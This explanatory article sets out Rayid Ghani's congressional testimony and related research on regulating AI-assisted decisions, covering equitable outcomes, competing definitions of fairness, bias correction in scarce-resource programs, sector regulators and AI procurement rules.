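# Rayid Ghani on how AI should be regulated and held accountable

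## Who is Rayid Ghani, and what has he told lawmakers?

Rayid Ghani is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, jointly appointed in machine learning and public policy. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software finds patterns in past data to make predictions. Ghani builds such software for governments, mostly to help them decide whom to assist or what to inspect first, and has twice testified to the US Congress about how to govern it. He thinks regulation should focus on what happens to people after AI plays a part in a decision, and that the agencies already responsible for each field, from lending to medicines, should regulate its use there. He also wants governments to set requirements for vendors when they buy AI.

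### From a presidential campaign to public agencies

Ghani graduated from Carnegie Mellon in 2001 and was chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Answers*, an interview from September 2023. Before the campaign, he directed analytics research at Accenture Labs, part of a consulting firm. Afterward, he moved to the University of Chicago because most businesses already used machine learning routinely, while governments and nonprofits had yet to get much out of it, according to the university's *Data Scientist Rayid Ghani Joins UChicago CS as Research Associate Professor*. There he founded a research center for data science and public policy and the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, a summer program in which computer scientists, statisticians and social scientists work on problems that governments and nonprofits bring them.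 He joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 2019 and still runs the fellowship there. A biography on the World Economic Forum's *Rayid Ghani* page calls him "a reformed computer scientist and wanna-be social scientist".

His policy views draw heavily on these projects. In *Equitable Algorithms*, his testimony to the House, Ghani (2020) pointed to work on lead poisoning in children, students at risk of not finishing school on time, and health and safety in rental housing. He also cited a system that identifies police officers at risk of harmful encounters with the public, which began with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina and was later adopted by other jurisdictions. In nearly all these examples, an agency has a few inspectors, counselors or social workers and must choose where to start on a long list of people or places that might need them.

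Lead poisoning shows how the software helps with that choice. A blood test detects lead only after a child has absorbed it, so a health department would rather find the dangerous homes first, but it cannot inspect every home. The developers gather past records of which children had lead in their blood and what the department could have known beforehand about them and their homes. The software looks for patterns that connect the two and uses them to give each current home a risk score. The department then inspects homes in order, starting with the highest risk, until the money runs out. A school district with only a few counselors can rank students the same way, and a housing department can rank apartment buildings.

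Suppose a city has 10,000 old homes, 500 of them with a lead hazard, and can visit only 200. Visiting homes at random would find about 10 hazards. If 120 of the 200 homes at the top of the software's list prove hazardous, the software has done far better than chance but has still made two kinds of mistake. The other 80 homes on the list are false positives, which the software flagged wrongly. The 380 hazardous homes that nobody visited are false negatives, which it should have flagged but didn't. Even a perfect algorithm would have left 300 hazardous homes unvisited, because the city could make only 200 visits.

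How much each mistake matters depends on the use. A false positive in lead inspection wastes an inspector's time. In lending, Ghani's example before both the House and the Senate, a false positive means that someone who would have repaid is marked as a likely defaulter and loses a loan. Somebody has to specify for the software how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Loan officers have always made that judgment too, mostly without writing it down.

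### The terms he uses

In all these cases a person uses the system's output to make the decision. Ghani calls this AI-assisted decision-making, and he told the House that algorithms should not decide critical matters on their own. He uses "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably, and in the Carnegie Mellon interview he described AI as "a set of tools to help us make better decisions". His two testimonies are mainly about systems that score and rank, rather than chatbots.

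Ghani uses "outcome" to mean what finally happens to the people a decision affects, as distinct from what the algorithm predicts. In the lead-poisoning example, the prediction is a home's risk score, and the outcome is whether the child who lives there stays healthy. Even when the score is right, the outcome can be bad if the inspector skips the visit or the landlord ignores the repair order. Equity means results that do not leave some groups worse served than others. Ghani wants agencies to make it a goal alongside efficiency, because a system designed only for efficiency may pass over the people who are hardest or most expensive to help.

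To find out whether that has happened, someone has to compare results across groups, often by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, gender or age on which law or policy forbids discrimination. This comparison is one form of audit, a check of a system's goals, construction, use or results against stated criteria. Audits look at the whole system, but the person whose loan application failed needs recourse, a way to learn why they were turned down and to get the decision changed. Ghani told the Carnegie Mellon interviewer that people often do not know where AI affects them, who answers for its mistakes, or whether they have any recourse.

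### February 2020: advice to regulators

On February 12, 2020, Ghani testified at a hearing on AI bias in financial services held by the Artificial Intelligence Task Force of the House Committee on Financial Services. His written testimony covered much more than finance. He argued that a fair algorithm doesn't guarantee a fair result, because people can make biased decisions based on its output, or the help offered may work better for some people than for others. He therefore asked Congress to aim for equitable outcomes from the whole process.

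Ghani made three recommendations. First, Congress should extend the existing sector regulators to cover AI-assisted decisions rather than create a single AI agency. Sector regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, each oversee one field. Second, these regulators would need training, processes and tools for the new work. Third, when governments buy AI systems that make critical decisions about people, their requests for proposals (RFPs) should require a plan for reaching equitable outcomes. An RFP is a document that states the buyer's requirements and invites vendors to bid.

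The space he gave each topic is a fair guide to his priorities at the time. He listed seven tasks for regulators, six items for their training, and three points about RFPs. The RFP points applied to corporations as well as government agencies.

### September 2023: advice to buyers

Ghani's next major appearance came three and a half years later. In between, he helped found Carnegie Mellon's Responsible AI initiative. At its launch he said the effort was "not about developing AI for the sake of AI", Technical.ly reported. The CMU Block Center's *Toward AI Accountability* (January 2023), a policy memo he wrote with 13 others, called for federal rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

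Ghani testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on September 14, 2023. In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) told the senators that policymakers had paid too little attention to the early stages of an AI system's life, specifically scoping and procurement. (The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that he also included design, testing and use, but his written testimony names only the first two.) Scoping means working out what problem the agency has, how it handles that problem today, and whether AI should be part of the solution. He argued for starting there because agencies at every level of government get many of their AI systems from vendors, consultants and researchers, so a mistake in the purchase later leads to a costly failure or harm to the public.

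He complained that organizations too often set out to buy "AI" before they have defined the problem. His example was a system that matches unemployed people with training programs. The main criteria for such a system have little to do with AI: whether more people end up in work, whether existing gaps between groups persist, and whether counselors and job seekers find it useful. In the Carnegie Mellon interview, which he gave before he left for Washington, he described policymakers as caught between hype that AI can solve every problem and fear that it will destroy the world.

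Much of the 2023 text repeats the 2020 text. The lending example returns almost word for word, as do the claim that AI forces society to state its values openly and a five-step sequence that runs from defining goals to monitoring the system after launch. But Ghani repeatedly changed who he expected to act.

| | House, 2020 | Senate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendation | Extend existing regulators to AI-assisted decisions | Buy AI for specific uses, never as a generic product |
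| Who must settle which values a system follows | "We", meaning society at large | The procurement process |
| Who needs training and tools | Regulatory agencies | Procurement teams |
| Who receives the record of a system's design and tests | The public, before deployment | The buyer, while it evaluates the software |

The last row shows a change of substance. In 2020 Ghani wanted regulators to define what an organization must release publicly before it puts a system into use. In 2023 a similar list described what a vendor should give a government customer. He still wanted developers to release documentation, but a vendor could satisfy the purchasing list without the public seeing the answers. Purchasing rules also bind only companies that sell to government, so they wouldn't cover a bank that builds its own lending model, the sort of case the House task force had met to discuss.

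The 2023 testimony also omits the 2020 text's list of regulators, its comparison of competing definitions of fairness and its list of the sources of bias. Involving affected communities, a recurring theme in 2020, became a separate recommendation.

Ghani did not present the new emphasis as a change of mind. The simplest explanation is that a financial services task force asked him about bias in finance, while a committee that oversees the workings of government asked him about acquisition. He still supported regulation, and told the Senate that guidelines and regulations were urgent for both public and private organizations. Another witness at the same hearing, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, made a tactical case for purchasing. She said federal buying could shape AI sooner and more directly than a law Congress might never pass.

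### Since 2023

Those two testimonies are still the main public record of Ghani's views on regulation. In May 2026, the policy section of his website listed them under "selected testimony", followed by two recent reports. Both reports are group work, so they are weaker evidence of what he personally thinks.

The earlier one is the O'Neill Institute's *Recommendations on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data & Analytics* (2024). Ghani sat on the working group behind it with members from the World Health Organization, Google and Mozambique's health ministry, among others. The guidance is for researchers and the people who decide which projects to fund or adopt. This is close to the role he gave procurement teams in 2023, in which the people who control the money ask hard questions before work begins.

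The second report bears more directly on his argument. *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (Ghani, Langston and colleagues, 2025) was written for officials below the federal level, under the auspices of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise US policymakers. Ghani is the first of its four authors. The report repeats several of his themes, including the advice to define the problem first and to evaluate the whole system, including the people in it, as well as the model. It also refers readers to the same scoping guide that he had recommended to the Senate as his own group's work. It cites as a warning MiDAS, a Michigan unemployment insurance system that falsely accused 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93 percent.

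Some of the National Academies guidance is new relative to the testimonies. It sorts AI uses into tiers, so that a low-risk tool gets a lighter review than a system that affects people's rights or benefits. It covers generative AI (the kind that produces text and images), which several states and cities had by then given to their staff. It also suggests running a new system in parallel with the existing human process to see whether the new system does any better. The guidance treats equity as one public value among several, whereas equity was the main goal in both testimonies. That may reflect the document's four authors and broad audience more than any change in Ghani's views. The National Academies had also specified that the document would offer guidance and make no recommendations, so it could not press Congress or anyone else to act. When the National Academies held a webinar on the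 document, two of Ghani's co-authors explained it, as Frueh (2025) reported in *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*.

In 2026, Ghani stresses evaluation on the front page of his website, *AI, Machine Learning, and Data Science for Real-World Impact*. He describes public health, criminal justice and homelessness prevention as areas where AI is "often discussed but rarely evaluated well", and lists randomized trials among his subjects. An agency might, for example, choose by lottery which neighborhoods get inspections guided by the software and which get the usual kind, then compare how many children in each group fall ill. Ghani has included trials in his policy advice since 2020. The fourth of his five steps is to run a trial before deployment and show that the system achieves its intended outcomes.

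## Why should rules aim at equitable outcomes?

Ghani wants a trial before deployment because good predictions don't guarantee good outcomes. He argues that rules should apply to the results of the whole process, which includes the algorithm, the human decision and the help or penalty that follows.

### A fair algorithm can feed an unfair result

Ghani gave the House the example of a system that identifies people at high risk of diabetes so that they can get preventive treatment. The predictions may be equally good for everyone, but the treatment may work much better for people with a certain genetic background. Suppose a clinic treats 100 people from each of two groups, all of whom would otherwise become diabetic, and the treatment protects 60 in one group and 20 in the other. The program has helped both groups but has also opened a gap between them, and inspecting the algorithm would not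 reveal the cause.

Ghani called this application bias and distinguished it from two kinds that arise earlier. One comes from the data, which may leave out part of the population or reflect past prejudice, as arrest records do where police have patrolled Black neighborhoods more heavily. Data can also be permanently missing. For example, a lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned down would have. The other kind comes from developers' choices. If they tell the software to match as many past decisions as possible, it will also reproduce the prejudice in those decisions, and Ghani thinks the people who set that goal are then to blame.

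It helps to identify the kind of bias, because the remedies differ. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, pointed out that students with jobs or family duties may be unable to attend after-school tutoring, and that a program offered only in English may fail people who speak another language at home. A school could fix either problem without changing the software.

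A later step can also make up for a biased algorithm. Ghani's evidence was a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, described in *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020). The office had a new unit for people who cycle through the courts on minor charges. The unit wanted to offer social services to those most likely to return, and it needed a list of 150 names. The researchers measured the list's recall, meaning the share of people who returned that the list had included, and found that it was lower for Hispanic people.

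They kept the scores unchanged and set a different cutoff for each racial or ethnic group, so that recall was about the same for every group. Precision, the share of people on the list who did return, fell from 72.7 percent to 70.7 percent. On a list of 150, that is 106 correct names instead of 109.

Three names seems a small loss for a fairer list, but the researchers cautioned that a fair list doesn't ensure fair outcomes. Ghani called the work preliminary when he described it to the House, and said only that the system, together with tailored services, had the potential to produce equitable results. The project shows that developers can repair a biased ranking after the fact. The trial in his five steps would have to establish whether the services then worked equally well for each group.

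### Putting a price on each mistake

Developers have to tell an AI system what to optimize and how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Ghani thinks it is useful that this forces them to make these values explicit.

A lender's values can change who gets a loan even when the algorithm's predictions stay the same. Suppose a default costs the lender $9,000, and turning away a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. If *p* is the chance that an applicant defaults, lending makes sense when 9,000 × *p* is less than 1,000 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is below 10 percent. Now suppose the lender also counts the harm to a good borrower who is denied a loan, and values it at $2,000. The cost of a wrongful denial rises to $3,000, and the cutoff rises to 25 percent. An applicant with a 15 percent risk of default, who would have been denied under the first cutoff, now gets the loan.

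Ghani would go further and have developers state these costs separately for people of different race, gender, income or education. He also conceded a weakness in the argument. The software needs a number, but nobody has to discuss it, and he told the House that the choice too often falls by default to the developer. A developer who never thinks about the matter may simply treat both mistakes as equally bad, and that value is as well hidden as anything a loan officer ever believed. So AI makes it possible to see the values, and a rule would still have to make someone look. (How an auditor might do that is a matter for a later section.)

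The choice of goal matters as much as the harm errors cause, so Ghani wants equity as a goal alongside efficiency. A job program, for example, might have $300,000 and two groups of 300 people to serve. Helping someone costs $1,000 in the first group and $3,000 in the second, where people also need child care and an interpreter. If the program maximizes the number of people it helps, it will spend everything on the first group and help all 300. If it must help equal numbers from each group, it can help only 75 from each, or 150 in total. Reasonable people could prefer either plan, or something in between. Ghani argues that if efficiency is the only goal, the program will follow the first plan without anyone having chosen it.

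### Five ways to call a loan decision fair

Even people who agree that lending should be fair may want different things. Ghani gave the House five definitions of a fair loan decision, using Black and white applicants as his example. Fairness could mean that the lender wrongly denies the same number of people in each group, or that any given applicant runs the same risk of a wrongful denial in either group. It could also mean that the same proportion of each group's denials are mistakes, or that people who deserve a loan have the same chance of being refused in either group. Under the fifth definition, fairness depends on whether lending narrows the gap in home ownership.

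An invented example shows how these can differ. Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. In both groups, the lender turns down 10 percent of those who would repay and 75 percent of those who would default.

| What someone might want equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrongful denials | 80 | 60 |
| Wrongful denials as a share of all applicants | 8% | 6% |
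| Wrongful denials as a share of all denials | 35% | 17% |
| Share of repayers turned down | 10% | 10% |
| Loans granted (a rough guide to home ownership) | 770 | 640 |

The lender can truthfully say that a creditworthy person has the same chance of getting a loan in either group. Members of group A can object that they suffer more wrongful denials, and that a denial in their group is twice as likely to be a mistake as one in group B. Members of group B can object that they get 130 fewer loans, which will widen the gap in home ownership if their group already had a lower ownership rate.

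Better intentions won't remove the conflict. If *r* is the proportion of a group that would repay, the share of denials that are wrong is 0.10*r* ÷ (0.10*r* + 0.75(1 − *r*)). With the same error rates in both groups, this share depends only on *r*, so it must differ when the groups repay at different rates. To raise group B's share to 35 percent without turning down more of its repayers, the lender would have to approve almost 190 more people who will default. That would cost the lender money and wouldn't help those borrowers. The conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the lender never wrongly turns anyone down. For the general result, Ghani cited the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 work on predicting reoffending.

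### Which mistakes matter most

Ghani's group uses a decision chart called the Fairness Tree to choose among such measures. It starts with whether the intervention will punish or help the people the system flags. If the intervention is punitive, such as denying a loan, it harms people flagged by mistake, so developers should compare false positives across groups. If it is assistive, such as forgiving a loan, the people harmed are those in need whom the system misses, so developers should compare false negatives.

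At the House hearing, Ghani applied this to a system that predicts who will commit a crime. If the police use its list to arrest people, disproportionate false positives in one group are far worse than missing someone, but if a mental health team uses the same list to offer support, missing people is far worse. The predictions are the same in both cases, so choosing a test of fairness requires knowing how they will be used.

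Another branch of the chart, for programs that can reach only a few of the people who need them, leads to a recommendation to compare recall, which is 100 percent minus the false negative rate. Recall makes gaps easier to see. If a small program misses 96 percent of the people in need in one group and 98 percent in another, the two rates look similar. Recall is 4 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second, so a person in need in the first group is twice as likely to get help.

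The rule narrows the choice of metric but doesn't settle it. Loan denial is punitive, so the chart points to false positives, but it includes three ways to count them: as a share of everyone in the group, of the people flagged, or of the people who should not have been flagged. These are the second, third and fourth rows of the table above, and they give different results, so someone still has to decide whose complaint counts most. Some interventions are also hard to classify, such as a housing inspection, which helps the tenant but may cost the landlord a lot.

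### What does fairness cost in accuracy?

Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same hearing that a fairness requirement in lending would "inevitably come at a cost to overall accuracy", in the form of more defaults or fewer loans to people who would have repaid. Ghani said that anyone can meet a chosen definition of fairness, if necessary by deciding almost at random, and that the question is whether society will accept the tradeoff. But he doubted that profits must fall, because lenders have never learned how the kinds of people they always turned down would have behaved as borrowers.

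In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) then measured how much accuracy they lost by making outcomes more equitable in four settings. Three came from their own projects. In Johnson County, Kansas, the task was to choose 500 people with a history of mental health needs for outreach before they returned to jail, and the researchers compared racial groups. In San Jose, California, it was to find apartment buildings with serious safety violations, and they compared richer and poorer neighborhoods. In El Salvador, it was to pick the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, from about 300,000, and they compared students who were old for their grade with the rest. The fourth setting used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask for classroom funding. The task was to find 1,000 requests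 likely to fail, and they compared schools by poverty level.

The researchers used the same method as in Los Angeles. They trained models on past data, then used a later period to work out how many names to take from each group to equalize recall while keeping the total fixed. They tested those numbers on a still later period, as an agency would have to do in practice. Before the correction, recall was 50 percent higher for white people in Kansas, and the disparity in El Salvador was as high as 250 percent. Correcting these gaps changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings, a difference too small to tell from chance.

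The likely reason is that a short list leaves out many people who are nearly as likely to be in need as the last people on it. Suppose an agency with 500 places replaces 40 people whose risk is 55 percent with 40 people from another group whose risk is 52 percent. On average, its list will include about one fewer person in need.

The same reasoning suggests where the result may fail. Rodolfa and colleagues expected larger trade-offs between fairness and accuracy where a program has room for many more people, or where the data predict one group's needs much worse than another's. Both conditions could easily hold in lending, where a bank may approve most applicants and knows little about people with no credit history. The studies are therefore weak evidence about bank lending, though they are good evidence about rationing scarce help. They also assume that everyone on a list costs the same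 to help, so they don't apply to the job program above, in which equal numbers cut the total in half.

Lamba and colleagues narrowed the finding further in 2021, when they compared several ways to reduce bias on the same four problems. Only methods that set separate cutoffs for each group worked consistently, and they did so with little loss of precision. Deleting the protected attribute from the data, which many policymakers assume will make a system fair, made the Kansas models slightly less fair and had no effect in San Jose. Other information in the data can stand in for the missing attribute, as a ZIP code often does for race. Rebalancing the training data helped in some settings but not in others. Choosing the fairest of many trained models removed the gap for DonorsChoose only by giving up nearly half the precision. The same group did both studies on the same data, so the second isn't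 independent confirmation of the first.

### Who should choose the definition?

Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, drew a different lesson from the conflict among definitions. He told the House hearing that regulating fairness in machine learning must begin with a precise definition of fairness. In his example, standard algorithms for predicting university applicants' grades guessed too high for men and too low for women, with a total bias of about 0.3 grade points. An algorithm from his own group, which lets the user set a limit on unfair behavior, kept the bias below 0.05 with only a small loss of accuracy. But someone had to choose a definition first. It could require equal average errors for men and women or equal average predictions, and no system can achieve both when the groups' actual grades differ.

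Thomas thought the choice should probably fall to regulators and social scientists, with computer scientists advising on what is possible. He added that a fixed definition would protect companies. Without one, a firm that meets a reasonable standard can still be accused of racism or sexism for failing a conflicting standard.

Ghani would settle the definition case by case, together with the people the system affects. The right measure depends on the intervention, as the Fairness Tree implies, and people who live with the errors may see harms that a regulator would miss. Because people find it hard to agree on fairness in the abstract, he prefers to show them early results from a real system, with the trade-offs in numbers, and let them argue about those. When he described this at the hearing, the task force's chairman, Bill Foster, said it "sounds ambitious" and wondered how anyone would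 assemble groups who could understand the technical details and also balance the winners against the losers.

That worry is fair, and it matters more in some fields than in others. A city attorney's office with one list of 150 people can hold such meetings. Thousands of lenders can't each negotiate a definition with their applicants, and borrowers would struggle to compare banks that used different ones. Thomas's approach seems better suited to lending and Ghani's to a single public program. Their views are closer than they seem, though, because Ghani also wanted regulators to set standards for equitable outcomes in their own fields. A regulator could consult the people affected, publish one definition for mortgages, and leave a health department free to choose another for lead inspections.

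### Federal policy since 2025

When Ghani testified in 2020, US law already had the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a policy that seems neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without a good reason. The law firm Taft, in *Executive Order 14281*, gives the example of an employer that requires a high school diploma, which could exclude more people from some groups than from others. Ghani's idea of equity is broader because it is a goal to design for as well as a ground for a lawsuit, but both equity and disparate impact begin with comparing results across groups.

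The federal government has since turned against the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered all agencies to give its enforcement low priority, on the grounds that it pushes institutions into race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that it would stop using the doctrine under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect in July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission had also ended its enforcement by August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In 2020 Ghani had named both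 agencies among those that should start to look at outcomes.

The bureau's rule also prohibits some special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups that have had less access to credit. These programs come closest to Ghani's fifth notion of fairness, that lending should narrow the gap in home ownership. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October 2026 to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) described in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is still unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

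States can set their own rules, and New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, as Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. This objection applies directly to the technique that worked best in Ghani's studies, because setting a separate cutoff for each racial group is explicitly race-conscious. The Los Angeles researchers discussed the legal debate over such cutoffs in 2020. A lender could instead search for a model that narrows the gap without treating applicants differently by race. Lamba and colleagues tried a similar search for the fairest model, but it often reduced precision substantially and in San Jose failed to close the gap at all.

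Programs that balance their lists by something other than race probably face fewer constraints. San Jose's correction compared neighborhoods by income, and El Salvador's compared students by age for their grade, so neither needed a racial cutoff.

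## Who should regulate AI?

In 2020, Ghani advised Congress to expand the role of existing regulators instead of creating a single AI agency, and he named seven. Four deal with finance or consumer protection: the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. The other three oversee food and drugs, campaign finance and communications.

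Ghani gave little reason at the time beyond the fact that these bodies exist and already enforce rules. His thinking is clearer in the 2023 testimony, where he warned that a system with good results in one setting "might yield just the opposite in another". Drug regulators already know how a missed diagnosis can harm a patient, and lending regulators know how a refused loan can harm a family, but a new agency would have to learn both. However, the list leaves out much of Ghani's own field. None of the seven bodies supervises school districts, police departments or city housing inspectors, so the use of AI in those places would need some other check, such as purchasing rules.

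### Rules about inputs and rules about results

Ghani told the House hearing that regulators usually control the inputs to a decision, and sometimes the procedure, but "rarely focus on the outcomes". A typical input rule forbids lenders from considering an applicant's race. Kearns made the same complaint about consumer finance law. Representative Sean Casten asked whether any of the five witnesses thought bias should be defined by inputs, and none did.

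Ghani's diagnosis was too broad for lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law center that represents the plaintiffs in the October 2026 lawsuit. Under this test, also called disparate impact, officials could already challenge a lending policy because of its results, but usually only after it had done harm. Ghani wanted lenders to show equitable results before they used a system, and to keep showing them afterward.

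Results can also be easier to check than inputs. When Foster asked whether regulators would need to see inside an algorithm, which companies like to keep secret, Thomas said it depends on the rule. A regulator enforcing a ban on using race may have to look inside for stand-ins such as ZIP codes. But it can check whether the software wrongly refuses one group more often by studying its decisions, without seeing any code.

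### Why removing race doesn't remove bias

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for hiding a protected attribute from an algorithm in the hope that its results will be fair. Ghani said this approach fails because other data can stand in for the attribute and because past inequality has already affected the outcomes the software learns to predict.

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply to a bank for loans, and 90 percent of each group would repay. 800 of the white applicants live north of the city's river, and 800 of the Black applicants live south of it. The bank's loan officers used to approve only people from the north, and its new software has learned to copy their decisions. It approves the 800 white and 200 Black applicants who live there. Among applicants who would repay, a Black person has an 80 percent chance of refusal and a white person has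 a 20 percent chance, although the software was never given anyone's race. If the regulator bans the use of addresses as well, the software may reproduce the same pattern using where people work or went to school.

Past inequality can cause a gap even without such stand-ins. If discrimination has left one group with less savings, and savings predict repayment, an accurate model will reject more people from that group. Kearns added that hiding an attribute can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. For example, a short credit history might signal risk in most people but not in recent immigrants, who haven't had time to build a longer one. Software without data on who is an immigrant will rate them all as riskier.

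No one can catch any of this without knowing who belongs to which group. In the river example, an examiner with no data on race would see 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals and could only guess who had lost out. Ghani therefore wants regulators to arrange for the collection of data on race, gender or income where organizations don't already record it. A lender can keep this information away from the software and use it only to check results, though collecting it sounds odd to people who think fairness means not asking.

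Auto lenders generally don't record race, so the CFPB estimated it from borrowers' surnames and addresses, using a method known as BISG. Makada Henry-Nickie, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House hearing that the effort became "extremely political" and ended up hurting consumers. Collecting the data directly would avoid the need to estimate race, but as Ghani pointed out, some people are more reluctant than others to give information about themselves, so the missing answers would also be a source of bias.

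### What would change at the CFPB

Suppose a lender wants its software to consider whether applicants have paid their rent on time. Under an input rule, a CFPB examiner would ask whether the law allows lenders to use this information. Ghani would start from the result. He told the hearing that if the goal were to narrow the gap in home ownership, such data "may or may not help us achieve that".

The bureau would then have the lender run a trial comparing the new software with the lender's current process, showing who gets loans under each. If the results met the bureau's standard, the lender could start using the software, but the bureau would keep monitoring it, and the approval might expire after a set time. The lender would also have to explain refusals. In 2023 Ghani noted that banks already send adverse action notices, which tell people why they didn't get a loan, and he wanted the same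 for AI-assisted decisions elsewhere.

The CFPB had already done something like this with Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning and unconventional data. The bureau gave Upstart a no-action letter, an assurance that it did not plan to take enforcement action, and reviewed the results. According to Henry-Nickie, the bureau reported that Upstart's approach raised approvals by nearly 30 percent and cut interest rates by as much as 17 percent, with no sign of unfair gaps between groups. The figures came from the company's own data, so they are weaker evidence than an independent trial would be.

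The bureau would also have to choose its measures carefully, because checking only loan approvals could miss disparities in interest rates. Henry-Nickie cited a study from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that algorithms had eliminated discrimination in loan approvals but that Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid 5.3 basis points (0.053 percentage points) more in interest. That is about $159 a year on a $300,000 loan.

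Trials have their own drawback, because the lender has to approve some people it would normally refuse. Kearns said that truly unbiased data would require granting some loans at random, which lenders rarely do, and Ghani hoped for "some smarter version of that". Henry-Nickie warned against experimenting with people's financial lives, and a borrower who defaults during a trial will indeed have a damaged credit record. She preferred small pilots under close supervision. A lender could, for instance, begin with applicants who just missed the cutoff.

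Foster offered one strong argument for a sector regulator. If a single lender accepts a fairness rule that lowers its profits, he asked, won't a competitor take its most profitable customers? Kearns didn't know of research on that exact question. A rule that binds every lender would at least stop competitors from gaining an advantage by ignoring it.

### What the Carnegie Mellon memo adds

Ghani and his co-authors set out a broader program in their memo for the CMU Block Center. The memo lists its authors alphabetically, so it is unclear which ideas were his, but he cited it in his Senate testimony as work that "we" had done.

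The 14 authors wanted organizations to assess an AI system's likely effects before using it, with templates and standards common to all federal agencies. They would require audits of systems above a certain level of risk. Industry would have to produce the evidence, but the audits would protect companies' trade secrets. They also suggested publishing ratings of how well companies comply. Since the government can't match private salaries for AI experts, they proposed giving research grants to academics who agree to spend some time working with agencies.

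In 2020, Ghani complained that regulators neglect outcomes. In the memo, he and his co-authors made nearly the opposite complaint, that the law focuses on outcomes without enough attention to process. The complaints differ partly because they use "outcomes" in different senses. The memo's complaint was about laws that react only after harm has occurred, while Ghani's testimony was about measuring results for different groups, starting before launch. He had also asked regulators for some process rules in 2020, such as a plan for each risk of inequity. Still, the two accounts of what current law lacks are rather different, and he hasn't explained how they fit together.

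### Who needs to learn about AI?

Ghani told the House that agencies didn't have the capacity to apply outcome rules. He wanted their staff to learn how to set a standard for equitable outcomes, judge whether a system's technical requirements match it, and decide when a system should expire. In 2023 he asked for much the same training for the officials who buy AI.

At the Senate hearing, Jacky Rosen, a senator and former programmer, asked how the government could get these skills. Ghani replied that companies had faced the same choice for 20 years, between building one central technical team to help everyone and training people in each department. He said, without giving figures, that training people in each department is what has worked. He explained that AI, unlike a word processor, has to be adapted to each program, so a central team would have to understand everything that every agency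 does. He would add AI to the training that staff already get for their own jobs.

Ghani said that good training of this kind is expensive and hard to expand, because trainees need to work on real problems with real data and have experts to help them. A recorded lecture costs little more for 10,000 viewers than for 100, but if every ten trainees need an expert, 10,000 trainees need 1,000 experts. He said that Carnegie Mellon and the Coleridge Initiative, a nonprofit he has worked with, had run such programs, but that there were far too few. In his written plan, universities would help first and agencies would build their own staff later. Carnegie Mellon could benefit from that plan, though agencies without expertise have to get it somewhere.

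The committee had discussed putting an AI representative in every agency, and its chairman, Gary Peters, had introduced a bill to create chief AI officers. Senator James Lankford had just raised a different worry, that people in these roles would see it as their job to increase the use of AI. He compared this to having "a screwdriver representative in each agency" who looks for more ways to use screwdrivers. He preferred to have AI specialists among an agency's existing technology staff.

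Ghani and Lankford agree more than this may suggest. Both think of AI as a tool for a particular job, and Ghani's proposal doesn't require an AI office. They differ on who should have AI skills, since Ghani would also train the people who run the programs. Lankford's objection is stronger for agencies that use AI than for those that regulate it, because a bank examiner who understands AI has no particular reason to want banks to use more of it.

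A central team still has advantages for small agencies that can't afford their own experts. Senator Maggie Hassan suggested vetting AI products in one place, as the government already does for cloud computing services. William Roberts, a former head of acquisition at the Defense Department's AI center, thought that would help. Asked a similar question, Ghani suggested an "80-20" split. He said about 80 percent of the requirements for AI purchases could be the same everywhere, while the rest, including the values a system should follow, would depend on its use. Regulators could divide their work the same way, with a central body writing common tests and each agency deciding what counts as a good result.

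### Would a license or a new agency work better?

At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal described a more centralized plan that he and Senator Josh Hawley had written, in which an oversight body would license new AI models. Developers would have to test their models, including by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Blumenthal asked the witnesses only about another part of the plan, a duty to tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them. Ghani supported that duty and said recourse mattered even more, but he didn't say what he thought of licensing.

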